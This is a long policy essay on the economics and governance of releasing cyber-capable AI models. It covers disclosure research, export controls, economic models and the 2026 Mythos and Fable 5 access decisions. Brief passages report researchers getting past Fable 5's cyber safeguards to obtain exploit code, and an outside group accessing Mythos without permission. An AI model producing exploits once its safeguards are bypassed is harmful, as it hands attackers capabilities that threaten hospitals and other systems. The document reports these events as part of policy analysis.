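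Arora, Telang and Xu study this choice more generally in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, vendors typically fix flaws more slowly than is best for society, so an authority acting for the public should shorten the protected period before disclosure to hurry them. They also find that giving a vendor more time doesn't always lead to a better fix.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared repair times using records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a company that ran a public database of flaws. Once a flaw became public, its vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. For a vendor with a 2% chance of releasing a repair each day, disclosure would raise that chance to about 5%, and the chance of a repair within a month from 45% to 79%. Vendors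 also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were faster than companies that kept their code secret.

A simple plot of related data appears to show the opposite. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that reanalyses software research, used records from 2001 to 2003 and found that publicly disclosed flaws went unrepaired for longer than those only the vendor knew about. This is probably because finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors repair those first. A study therefore has to compare flaws of similar severity. Arora and colleagues tried to do this, but finders may still have chosen when to publish for reasons missing from the records.

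Disclosure also helps attackers. *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2004) found that attacks became more frequent after a flaw was published and then declined. In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, researchers at the security company Symantec, used records from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. The attacks before disclosure lasted ten months on average, so secrecy had not protected everyone. But they usually targeted a few victims, and after disclosure the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

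A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old program with the new one. Everyone who hasn't installed the patch is then in more danger than before. Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. A deadline for the vendor to release a patch does little to protect a hospital that can't install it.

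Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw decides when to disclose it, but follows a norm of first allowing time for repair. The vendor can ask for more time but has no veto, which matters because it has its own reasons to keep the flaw quiet. This arrangement doesn't need a licensing office to judge thousands of flaws a year. The people who know the flaw and the software work out the details, while CERT and similar bodies set an example and help when one flaw affects many vendors.

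The norm is weakest where finders can gain by breaking it. A researcher who wants a good reputation usually gains by following it, since other researchers and vendors will know who broke it. But a finder can sell a flaw to a criminal or to a company that builds spyware for governments, and both would want the flaw to stay unrepaired.

### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

In December 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to restrict part of that trade because they were worried about companies that sold surveillance tools to repressive governments. The Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control, though each country writes and enforces its own rules.

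They added controls on products for making, delivering or operating "intrusion software", roughly software that evades a computer's defences to take data or change how the computer works. They also controlled the technology for developing intrusion software, which could include an explanation of how to exploit a particular flaw. They did not control the intrusion software itself, so that nobody would need a licence just because their computer was infected.

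The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), the US agency in charge of these export rules, proposed a version that drew many objections. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, security companies such as Symantec and FireEye said that the definition of intrusion software covered ordinary protective products, which also change how a system runs. Researchers often show that a flaw is real by writing a small program that exploits it. A researcher in Texas could have needed an export licence to send that program to a vendor in Germany, and the flaw would have stayed open while they waited. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a 2015 contest in Japan, where researchers demonstrate new flaws so that vendors can fix them, because it was unsure how to comply with the rules.

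Officials made a mistake similar to the one in the encryption controls. They defined the danger by what the software could do, and defenders' tools did the same things. They learned this only when defenders read the draft. By late July 2015, two months after publishing the draft, they had decided to write a new one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015). Since the wording came from an international agreement, the United States also had to persuade the other members to change it. That took until December 2017, when the group exempted technology exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) calls the changes limited, but they removed the worst obstacle to coordinated disclosure across borders.

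The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) put the controls into American law. They took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Under a broad exception for authorised cybersecurity exports, companies can send most of the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. They still need a licence for many sales to governments such as China's and Russia's, and they can't use the exception if they have reason to know that the customer will break into computers without permission.

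European countries applied the controls much earlier, from the end of 2014, but they did not always use their power to refuse exports. In 2015, Italy gave Hacking Team, a Milan spyware company, a general licence to export to dozens of countries. That July, someone leaked the company's internal files, which showed sales to Sudan and other repressive governments. Italy withdrew the general licence the following spring.

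## What do economic models say about who should decide on releasing a dual-use AI system?

The export controls on encryption and intrusion software restricted programs based on what they could do, so they hindered defenders as well as attackers. An AI model that finds software flaws raises the same problem, and it complicates the earlier test for when a central decision beats local ones. That test assumes each unit of protection has roughly the same effect on outsiders, as spraying against mosquitoes did. But one customer may use an AI model to protect a hospital's patients, while another uses it to shut the hospital down.

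Screening users can be better for outsiders than admitting everyone or no one, even if the screening is inaccurate. Suppose 100 people want to use a dual-use model, of whom 98 are defenders who each produce 1 unit of benefit for outsiders and two are attackers who each cause them 60 units of harm. Admitting everyone leaves outsiders 22 units worse off, and admitting no one has no effect on them. A check that stops one attacker but wrongly turns away ten defenders leaves them 28 units better off.

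Developers, governments and users each have part of the knowledge needed for sorting. Dessein's result supports leaving the decision to the developer only if the developer's aims are close enough to the public's.

Whoever decides on release also has to consider how soon a rival will offer an equivalent system, which wasn't a factor in the example of the two towns. In the earlier example of a tool that might do harm for ten years, a one-year trial could prevent nine years of harm. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months, withholding this one prevents at most six months of harm.

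Vaccines and levees are a poor guide in other ways too. An engineer can estimate how far a levee will raise the river, but attackers change their methods to get around defences, so an estimate based on last year's attacks may already be wrong. Congress could also put one commission in charge of the Mississippi, whereas no government has power over every AI laboratory.

### Why a tax on harm may not be enough

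An authority could leave the release decision to the developer and charge it for the harm its system does. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a working paper not yet peer reviewed, shows why this can fail.

In one model, a single developer has a finished AI system and faces a large population of identical households. In the first of two periods, the developer can sell the system to everyone or only to a limited group, called a beta test. The more people use it, the more likely everyone is to learn how harmful it is. In the second period, the developer sells it to everyone or withdraws it. Each user imposes some harm on everybody else, but the developer suffers little or none of that harm and can charge users the full value of the system. Without regulation, it therefore releases too much.

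Suppose that in each period a copy is worth 10 to its user and does either no harm or 50 of harm to other people. The regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the system is harmful, so it expects 15 of harm per copy, more than the copy is worth. The developer puts the chance at 10% and expects only 5. If the regulator taxes the actual harm afterwards, the developer expects to keep 5 per copy after tax, so it sells to everyone immediately. It will pay in full for any harm, but it decided to release based on its own lower estimate of the risk.

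The tax is even weaker if the developer can't be made to pay more than it earned. It then owes at most 10 a copy, so even a developer that shared the regulator's fears would expect to pay only 3 a copy and would go ahead.

The regulator could instead charge for expected harm in advance, at 15 a copy. This prevents an immediate full release, but the developer may still run a test at a loss, since good news would let it sell to everyone later. The developer thinks good news is 90% likely, while the regulator thinks 70%, so the developer values the test too highly and includes too many people. To correct this, the regulator would have to base the tax on the developer's beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that the regulator can't observe those beliefs, and that a developer asked about them would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less.

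They propose that the regulator limit how many copies are sold, in two stages. First, the regulator either allows full release, if it expects little enough harm, or requires a test and caps the number of users. After a test, it uses the results to decide whether to approve full release or order a withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator will sell as many copies as the cap allows.

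The table continues the example for a system whose true chance of being harmful is 30%. A test on 1% of the population has a 63% chance of revealing whether the system is harmful, and a test on 10% has a 79% chance.

| Policy | Share of people who get the system at first | Average gain per person over both periods |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100% | −10.0 |
| Tax on actual harm | 100% | 2.0 |
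| Tax on expected harm | 15% | 5.04 |
| Required test, then approval | 11% | 5.06 |

Preventing an immediate full release accounts for almost all the improvement over a tax on actual harm. The oversized test makes the outcome only slightly worse here, so a regulator that could only tax expected harm would still do well.

These results assume a very good regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues judge welfare by the regulator's own beliefs, so its estimate of the risk is correct by definition. The regulator also knows what the system is worth and how much a test will reveal, and it wants only what is best for society. The paper mentions only in its conclusion that firms might capture the regulator.

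In the example, the required test does better than a tax on actual harm when the real chance of harm is above about 23%. If the developer's estimate of 10% is correct, the average gain is 14 with the tax but only 7.8 with the required test. In that case, the regulator has delayed a good system for most people, and it also blocks the system in the second period if the test reveals nothing.

The assumption that households are identical is also a problem for dual-use systems. Most of the harm from a hacking tool would come from a few attackers, whom a sensible developer would keep out of the test. A trial in fifty hospitals might show how well the system repairs software but give little evidence of what an extortion gang would do with it. Experts hired to attack with the system could provide some of that evidence. Guerreiro and colleagues mention this practice, known as red-teaming, but leave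 it out of their analysis.

If even the first release is irreversible, there is no second stage, and the best the regulator can do is allow or forbid the system based on its initial estimate. A developer can still run a hosted test before publishing the weights, but the test leaves some uncertainty.

An early version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), reached a very different conclusion. It found that regulatory approval was not enough, while required testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. The developer in that version also chose how novel a system to build, and a rule about release left it with an incentive to build something too risky. In the 2026 version the system already exists, so the two-stage remedy does not address that choice.

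### A head start for defenders

A limited release can also give defenders time to prepare. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies this as a game between an attacker, a defender and a laboratory with a new AI model.

The laboratory first decides whether to release the AI model to both sides at once, give it to the defender alone for a chosen number of weeks, or keep it from both. The defender and attacker then compete over up to three software flaws for 48 weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users take about nine weeks to install the patch. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work one out from the shipped patch. Each side attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on its AI model.

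Each week that the attacker uses an exploit, the exploit does damage in proportion to the share of machines without the patch. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The laboratory's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a penalty for every week it withholds the AI model from the attacker.

A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average. The table shows the same calculation for the success rates that Landolt and colleagues use for Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview. It covers a single flaw and leaves out exploits derived from the patch.

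| Who has the newer model | Attacker's average time to an exploit | Defender's average time to ship a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides get the newer model, the attacker saves more time than the defender, and the attacker's lead grows from about a week and a half to three weeks. The defender finishes first if only the defender has the newer model. Installing the patch takes the same time in every case, so an attacker with an earlier exploit can target more unpatched machines.

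In the full game, giving both sides better models raises attack frequency from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos, while the defender's welfare barely changes. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race. If the attacker has Opus 4.6 instead of Mythos, the defender's welfare rises from −13.2 to −9.5. The unit is the damage an exploit does in a week when no machine has the patch. The laboratory's best choice is to give the defender a head start of 24 weeks.

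Nobody has measured the success rates behind these results. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. These personas read test results and developers' documents, then estimated how often each AI model would succeed at each step. For each of four successive releases, Landolt and colleagues drew new rates at random, varying them by about as much as the personas' estimates differed. A head start was best in 80% to 95% of the random draws, depending on the release.

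This is weaker support than it sounds. Like the ten laboratories that all relied on one misleading test, five personas of one AI model reading the same documents could easily make the same mistake, and the spread of their answers wouldn't reveal it.

Such mistakes probably wouldn't change the direction of the result. If the panel overrated the defender and underrated the attacker at every step, each by one standard deviation of the personas' answers, the attacker would finish about three weeks ahead even during the head start. But it would finish almost seven weeks ahead if both sides had Mythos, so the head start would still help. The panel's estimates matter much more for the size of the benefit and how long the head start should last.

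The direction of the result comes mostly from how the game is set up. A head start helps the defender in almost any contest where the attacker has to wait, and the attacker has to wait in this game because nobody steals the AI model or publishes an equivalent. The game also has only one defender, so the laboratory never has to choose between a large bank and a volunteer who maintains a software library.

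Landolt and colleagues also assume that each week of delay costs 0.05, so the 24-week head start costs 1.2 and improves the defender's welfare by about 3.5. If each week cost more than about 0.15, a head start of that length would do more harm than good, although a shorter one might still be worthwhile. They also assume the laboratory is generous, valuing the defender's welfare as much as its own costs. Even so, they concede that it may choose a shorter head start than is best for society.

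### Who has to wait when a laboratory withholds a model

Commey drops the assumption that attackers have to wait for an AI model's release. When a laboratory withholds a model, a well-funded criminal group might steal it, train an imitation on its answers or use a foreign equivalent. A small hospital might have none of these options, so the restriction could delay the hospital longer than the criminals.

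Suppose the group has an 80% chance of finding a good substitute within a year, and the hospital has a 30% chance. Publishing the weights gives both of them access if they can run the model. Publication then raises the group's chance of having the capability after a year by 20 percentage points and the hospital's by 70.

If the capability lets the hospital prevent 100 of damage and lets the group cause 200, publication adds 70 of protection and 40 of harm, for a net benefit of 30. But publication may also help casual attackers who would never find a substitute on their own. If they do another 50 of harm, the total harm of 90 exceeds the 70 of protection.

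The effect of withholding also depends on the time horizon. In Commey's model, an actor who hasn't found a substitute is as likely to find one next year as this year. After two years, the group has a 96% chance of having one and the hospital 51%, so publication adds 4 percentage points for the group and 49 for the hospital. Withholding does less to stop the group as time passes, but it still stops the casual attackers.

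If a capability is equally useful to attackers and defenders, publishing it generally adds more to the side that is slower to find a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes so much faster than attackers that publication adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders.

The same reasoning applies to a head start, which can fail if attackers find a substitute before defenders have installed their repairs. In Commey's illustrative figures, defenders take about five months on average to install repairs, and attackers take about thirteen to find a substitute. A 24-week head start then has a 58% chance of success. If attackers take only five and a half months on average, the chance falls to 47%, and even an unlimited head start would raise it only to 53%.

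Five and a half months may be realistic. Commey cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which leading open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But the gap between release dates is only a rough guide to how long a particular attacker will wait. An attacker who steals a model may not wait at all, and one without the necessary hardware may wait much longer.

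### The economic case for and against open weights

The best economic argument for open weights is that they reach defenders no laboratory would think to select. Thousands of maintainers know different programs, languages and legal systems, and adding more people with the same expertise as one company's security team would not replace them. Users can also keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt the model and continue working if a provider raises its prices or withdraws its service. A laboratory that keeps its model closed doesn't bear the loss of these benefits, so it has little reason to weigh them.

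Open-weight models can also be cheap to run. Commey reports the institute's estimates that, at advertised prices, one long simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help a poor criminal as much as they help a small hospital search for its own flaws.

The main arguments against open weights are that they make casual misuse possible and that a published model can't be recalled. Safeguards built into a published model reduce casual misuse because many people won't take the trouble to remove them, though skilled attackers can. Commey's basic case assumes that the safeguards prevent 62% of casual misuse and reduce the work defenders get done by 13%. Under these assumptions, publishing a model with safeguards is better than publishing it without them, but it would be worse if casual misuse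 were rare.

If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding this one no longer affects that state. Suppose publication would save defenders 10 units a year and add 6 units a year of harm from casual misuse. At the 35% annual discount rate that Commey uses, a lasting net gain of 4 units a year is worth about 11 today, so publication is worthwhile if the expected loss from being unable to recall the model is below 11. At a 10% rate, the limit would be 40. A high rate makes sense if newer models will soon overtake this one, but then that loss should also be smaller.

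Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards did best in 44% of them, a head start followed by publication in 31%, permanent controlled access in 18% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions, so they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, publishing with safeguards did best in 33% of cases and permanent controlled access in 32%.

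Controlled access did best when casual misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes. Publishing with safeguards gained most from productive volunteer defenders. Its share rose from 27% when their productivity was in the lowest quarter of its range to 60% when it was in the highest. No one has good figures for any of these quantities, so the model can't settle whether a particular laboratory should publish its weights.

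### How much access a firm gives its AI

After a release, each customer must still decide how much of its own data and systems the AI can reach. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that makes this decision together with its security spending. Wider use raises productivity but also gives attackers more ways in. Where access controls are weak, a more capable AI comes with broader access, so a break-in does more damage.

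In the model, θ is the AI's capability, m is how well the firm has prepared its work for AI, and L is the scale of the losses from a breach. The firm chooses its level of use, x, and its security spending, y:

profit = (θ + m)x − x²/2 − [x/(x + y)]·Lθx − y

The fraction x/(x + y) is the chance of a breach, and Lθx is the damage if one happens. When Lθ is at least 1, the firm's best level of use works out as

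x = θ + m + 1 − 2√(Lθ)

Larger losses therefore reduce use. But a firm counts only its own losses, and when a hospital's systems go down, its patients suffer too. Suppose m is 10, and L is 4 if the firm counts only its own losses and 9 if it counts everyone's.

| AI capability | Level of use the firm chooses | Best level for society |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 |

The firm uses too much AI in both cases. The better AI makes this worse, because the firm expands its use when it should cut back. Choi finds more generally that harm to outsiders widens the range of conditions in which society would do better to use a more capable AI less.

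Better access controls would help both the firm and outsiders, because an AI that can reach only the records it needs does less damage if someone takes it over. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more access than the agents needed. A regulator that looked only at which AI models developers release would miss the harm that this excess access can cause.

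### Comparing the models

| Model | Who decides | Can the authority be mistaken or self-interested? | Unmeasured quantity that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | A regulator, after the developer has built the system | No; the paper mentions capture only as a caveat | The real chance of harm, and how much a limited test reveals about it |
| Landolt and colleagues | The laboratory | There is no regulator, but the laboratory counts its own cost of delay | The cost of delay, and whether attackers really have to wait |
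| Commey | The laboratory, judged by what is best for society | Partly, as a lump-sum cost of controlled access | How soon attackers and defenders find substitutes, and how much casual misuse publication adds |
| Choi | The firm that uses the AI | The firm's decision involves no regulator | How far a more capable AI brings broader access, and how much of the loss falls on outsiders |

Commey's model comes closest to including a bad authority. It can apply a one-off penalty to controlled access for dangers such as political capture or a break-in at the provider, though the basic case sets this penalty at zero. When Commey varied the penalty, controlled access did best in 26% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range and 13% in the highest. This is a large effect for a penalty that is so hard to estimate, and it suggests that the case for central control depends heavily on who would exercise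 it.

Guerreiro et al. and Landolt et al. both favour a limited first release and cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as an example, but they would choose different participants. A regulator that wants to learn about harm needs users who resemble the eventual public, including some who might misuse the system, while a laboratory that wants to protect people needs defenders who can repair important software quickly. Trusted defenders serve the second purpose much better than the first, so if no harm occurs during their trial, that is poor evidence that general release would be safe.

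Who should decide also depends on how soon others are likely to release an equivalent system. If a foreign laboratory is likely to publish one within five months, a national regulator's cap on users helps mainly if defenders install fixes in that time. If no equivalent is likely for several years, the regulator has time to test the system and act on the results, and a mistaken release by one developer would do more damage.

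Commey recommends that anyone who claims a restriction buys time should name the groups it affects, estimate how soon each could find a substitute, and say what protection defenders will have and by when. The decider should then review the restriction if a comparable foreign model appears, running costs fall sharply, or defenders fail to deliver promised repairs.

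## Who decided on access to the strongest cyber-capable AI models in 2026?

Anthropic had to choose between policies like these in spring 2026, and at first it decided alone. By the end of June, the US Commerce Department had approved a list of organisations that could use the company's strongest model. Congress passed no law on the subject during that time.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview, which had written 181 working exploits for Firefox, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a restricted release to eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. These organisations could use the model to search for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free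 use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic made this decision as the model's owner, relying mostly on its own tests. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected less careful developers to have similar models soon, so it wanted defenders to start fixing flaws first. It had discussed the model with US officials but chose the partners itself.

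This was the head start in the economic models, but with no fixed end. Anthropic would hold back general release until it had safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs.

### The White House objection

Within weeks, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations, for a total of roughly 120. The White House told the company it opposed this. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relies on Bloomberg's interview with an unnamed official, gives two reasons. Officials were worried about misuse, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using it.

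Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. Neither report mentions a legal power behind the objection, so it seems to have been a request.

The worry about misuse had some basis. On the day Anthropic announced the programme, a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos without permission. The details are still unclear, but every new partner is another possible way in. If each partner had an independent 1% chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one doing so that year would be 39% with 50 partners and 70% with 120. Anthropic could shut out an intruder it noticed, but not someone who had stolen the weights.

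The government's argument about computing power is harder to accept because the government was itself a customer for a scarce service and benefited from having few others, whereas Anthropic benefited from adding customers. The two were also in a separate dispute. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

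On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, over twice the number the White House had opposed adding. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that this followed several weeks of work with partners and the US government, so officials had presumably dropped their objection. The new organisations included some in power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet security requirements before it got access.

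Anthropic chose partners mainly by how many people an attack on them could hurt, which it estimated at more than 100 million for most partners. This is a sensible way to share out a limited supply, but it puts small organisations last. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best available tools, but about 200 organisations had them.

### Executive Order 14409

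CyberScoop reported that President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity hours after that announcement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a system for reviewing models before release.

The system starts with a classified benchmark that tests what a model can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate". Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train models to do well on it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials have applied the same threshold to every company.

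Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer can then work with officials to select trusted partners, who get the model early to protect important systems.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long those partners then have exclusive access to the model. A developer could therefore finish the government's review on time and still wait months to launch the model publicly.

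Under another clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models. This limits only what agencies can do under that part. A later clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the order gives developers no rights they can enforce in court.

The order also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. These provisions address Glasswing's bias towards large organisations and the risk that its partners would find flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

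The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says early review may reveal ways to abuse a model before the public gets it. But developers might decline to take part, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The report also warns that storing sensitive details about models and threats in federal systems would make those systems a target. The order provided no new money for this work.

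### The export controls of June

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive told officials about this, and a frenzied discussion followed inside the administration, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

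On 12 June, the US government used export control law to order Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive didn't explain the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

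The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That's possible, but leaving the models on would have risked breaking the order thousands of times a day.

News reports differ on the dates. Techzine puts the start on 13 June. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the length at two weeks, while Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) puts it at about three weeks. The dates below come from Anthropic's own statements, including *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

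| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Suspended for all users | Suspended for all users |
| 26 June | Still suspended | Government approves its return to selected US organisations |
| 30 June | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| 1 July | Available again worldwide | Available to the approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

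The controls therefore lasted 18 days, and the public was without Fable 5 for 19 after having it for only three.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the 26 June approval in a letter. Gold reports in *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model* that Lutnick had decided there were appropriate safeguards for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. The organisations named in an annex no longer needed an export licence for the model, even for their foreign employees. In *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Albergotti and Smith (2026) put the number of these organisations at more than 100, including government agencies.

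Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. The government knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so Fable's safety depended much more on its safeguards.

To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government tests.

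### GPT-5.6 and the choice of recipients

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter. It had shown officials the new models and what they could do, and at their request it began with a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. In *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*, Combs (2026) quotes the company describing this as a short-term step towards a wider launch.

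Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. According to Techzine, he accepted that powerful models needed extensive safety tests but didn't think the government should decide which organisations got access to the models. A government may be well placed to judge whether a model is dangerous without knowing which of ten thousand hospitals and software firms would use it best.

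OpenAI got the government's approval for a broad launch on 8 July, twelve days after its limited launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's consent was hardly voluntary, since it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with a large customer. Either way, agreeing delayed its broad launch by only twelve days, and refusing could have harmed it much more.

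In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration was taking control of who could use new models from both companies, citing two people familiar with the matter. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the claim that partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme, now needed government approval.

A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that companies worked with the government voluntarily and still decided when and how widely to release their models. Accounts of the CNBC report also differ on how far the change had gone. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, in Greek, says only that the two programmes might come to need approval under a new mechanism. Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, in Romanian,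 likewise describes the White House's coordinating role in the future tense. The mechanism was apparently connected with Gold Eagle, a programme the White House had launched that week to find and fix security flaws.

The July reports are therefore better evidence of officials' plans than of what they were already doing with every partner. Lutnick's annex is firmer evidence because it shows that the government had already decided at least once who could use a model. The official's denial could also be legally accurate. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the companies still had formal authority over their releases, but some of the real authority had shifted to the government.

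### A framework that few people have read

The review framework was due on 1 August, and the administration said it had finished on time. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not say what was in the document, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

In a September letter, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework for reviewing frontier AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that officials had previewed the framework for selected technology companies and had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The organisations argued that this favoured the largest laboratories.

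A company that knows the rules can run the right tests in advance and plan its launch around the review, while one that first learns of them when its model is ready may lose a month. If competitors are five months behind, that month is a fifth of its lead. Many small developers probably don't have a model that would reach the threshold, so the secrecy would affect them little, but they can't be sure because the threshold is classified.

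There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, but a much weaker one for hiding the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners and any appeals procedure. American companies made similar complaints about encryption licences in the 1990s.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two aren't independent criticisms. The question about foreign governments matters because the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and a ban on sharing would remove that outside check.

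### From lists to applications

In August, Anthropic began to widen access to Mythos 5 again. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes plans to build the model into security tools that hospitals and utilities already use. These tools could bring the model to defenders who would never get onto a partner list. SecurityWeek reported that Glasswing also continued to grow, with US government partners involved.

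On 6 October, Anthropic opened an expanded verification programme with three levels of access. Security teams apply for the level that suits their work, and Glasswing's members move into one of the three. By the time of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organisations could apply to use that model too. Mythos 5.2 costs 68% less per unit of text than Mythos Preview did after the free credits. Anthropic still does the vetting, but defenders no longer have to be important enough for Anthropic to approach them first.

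OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra similarly. Its September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model would go first to a limited set of organisations from 3 September and reach paying customers over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI had judged under its own safety rules that Astra had reached a critical level of cyber capability. Because the government's framework is secret, outsiders can't easily tell what part officials played.

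Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the Commerce Department's testing centre, which had examined Fable 5's safeguards in June, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political influence over the findings, while others hoped the connection would bring the centre more money. The NSA has its own experts for the classified benchmark, so the government isn't necessarily poorly informed, but the centre's problems mean that the public sees less of what the government knows.

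By December, the administration and six companies were setting deadlines for outside audits under a separate voluntary accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### What restricted access achieved

By early June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to the news aggregator Particle News, it found 23,019 possible flaws there, of which Anthropic estimated that 6,202 were serious. More than 90% of the findings that reviewers checked were real.

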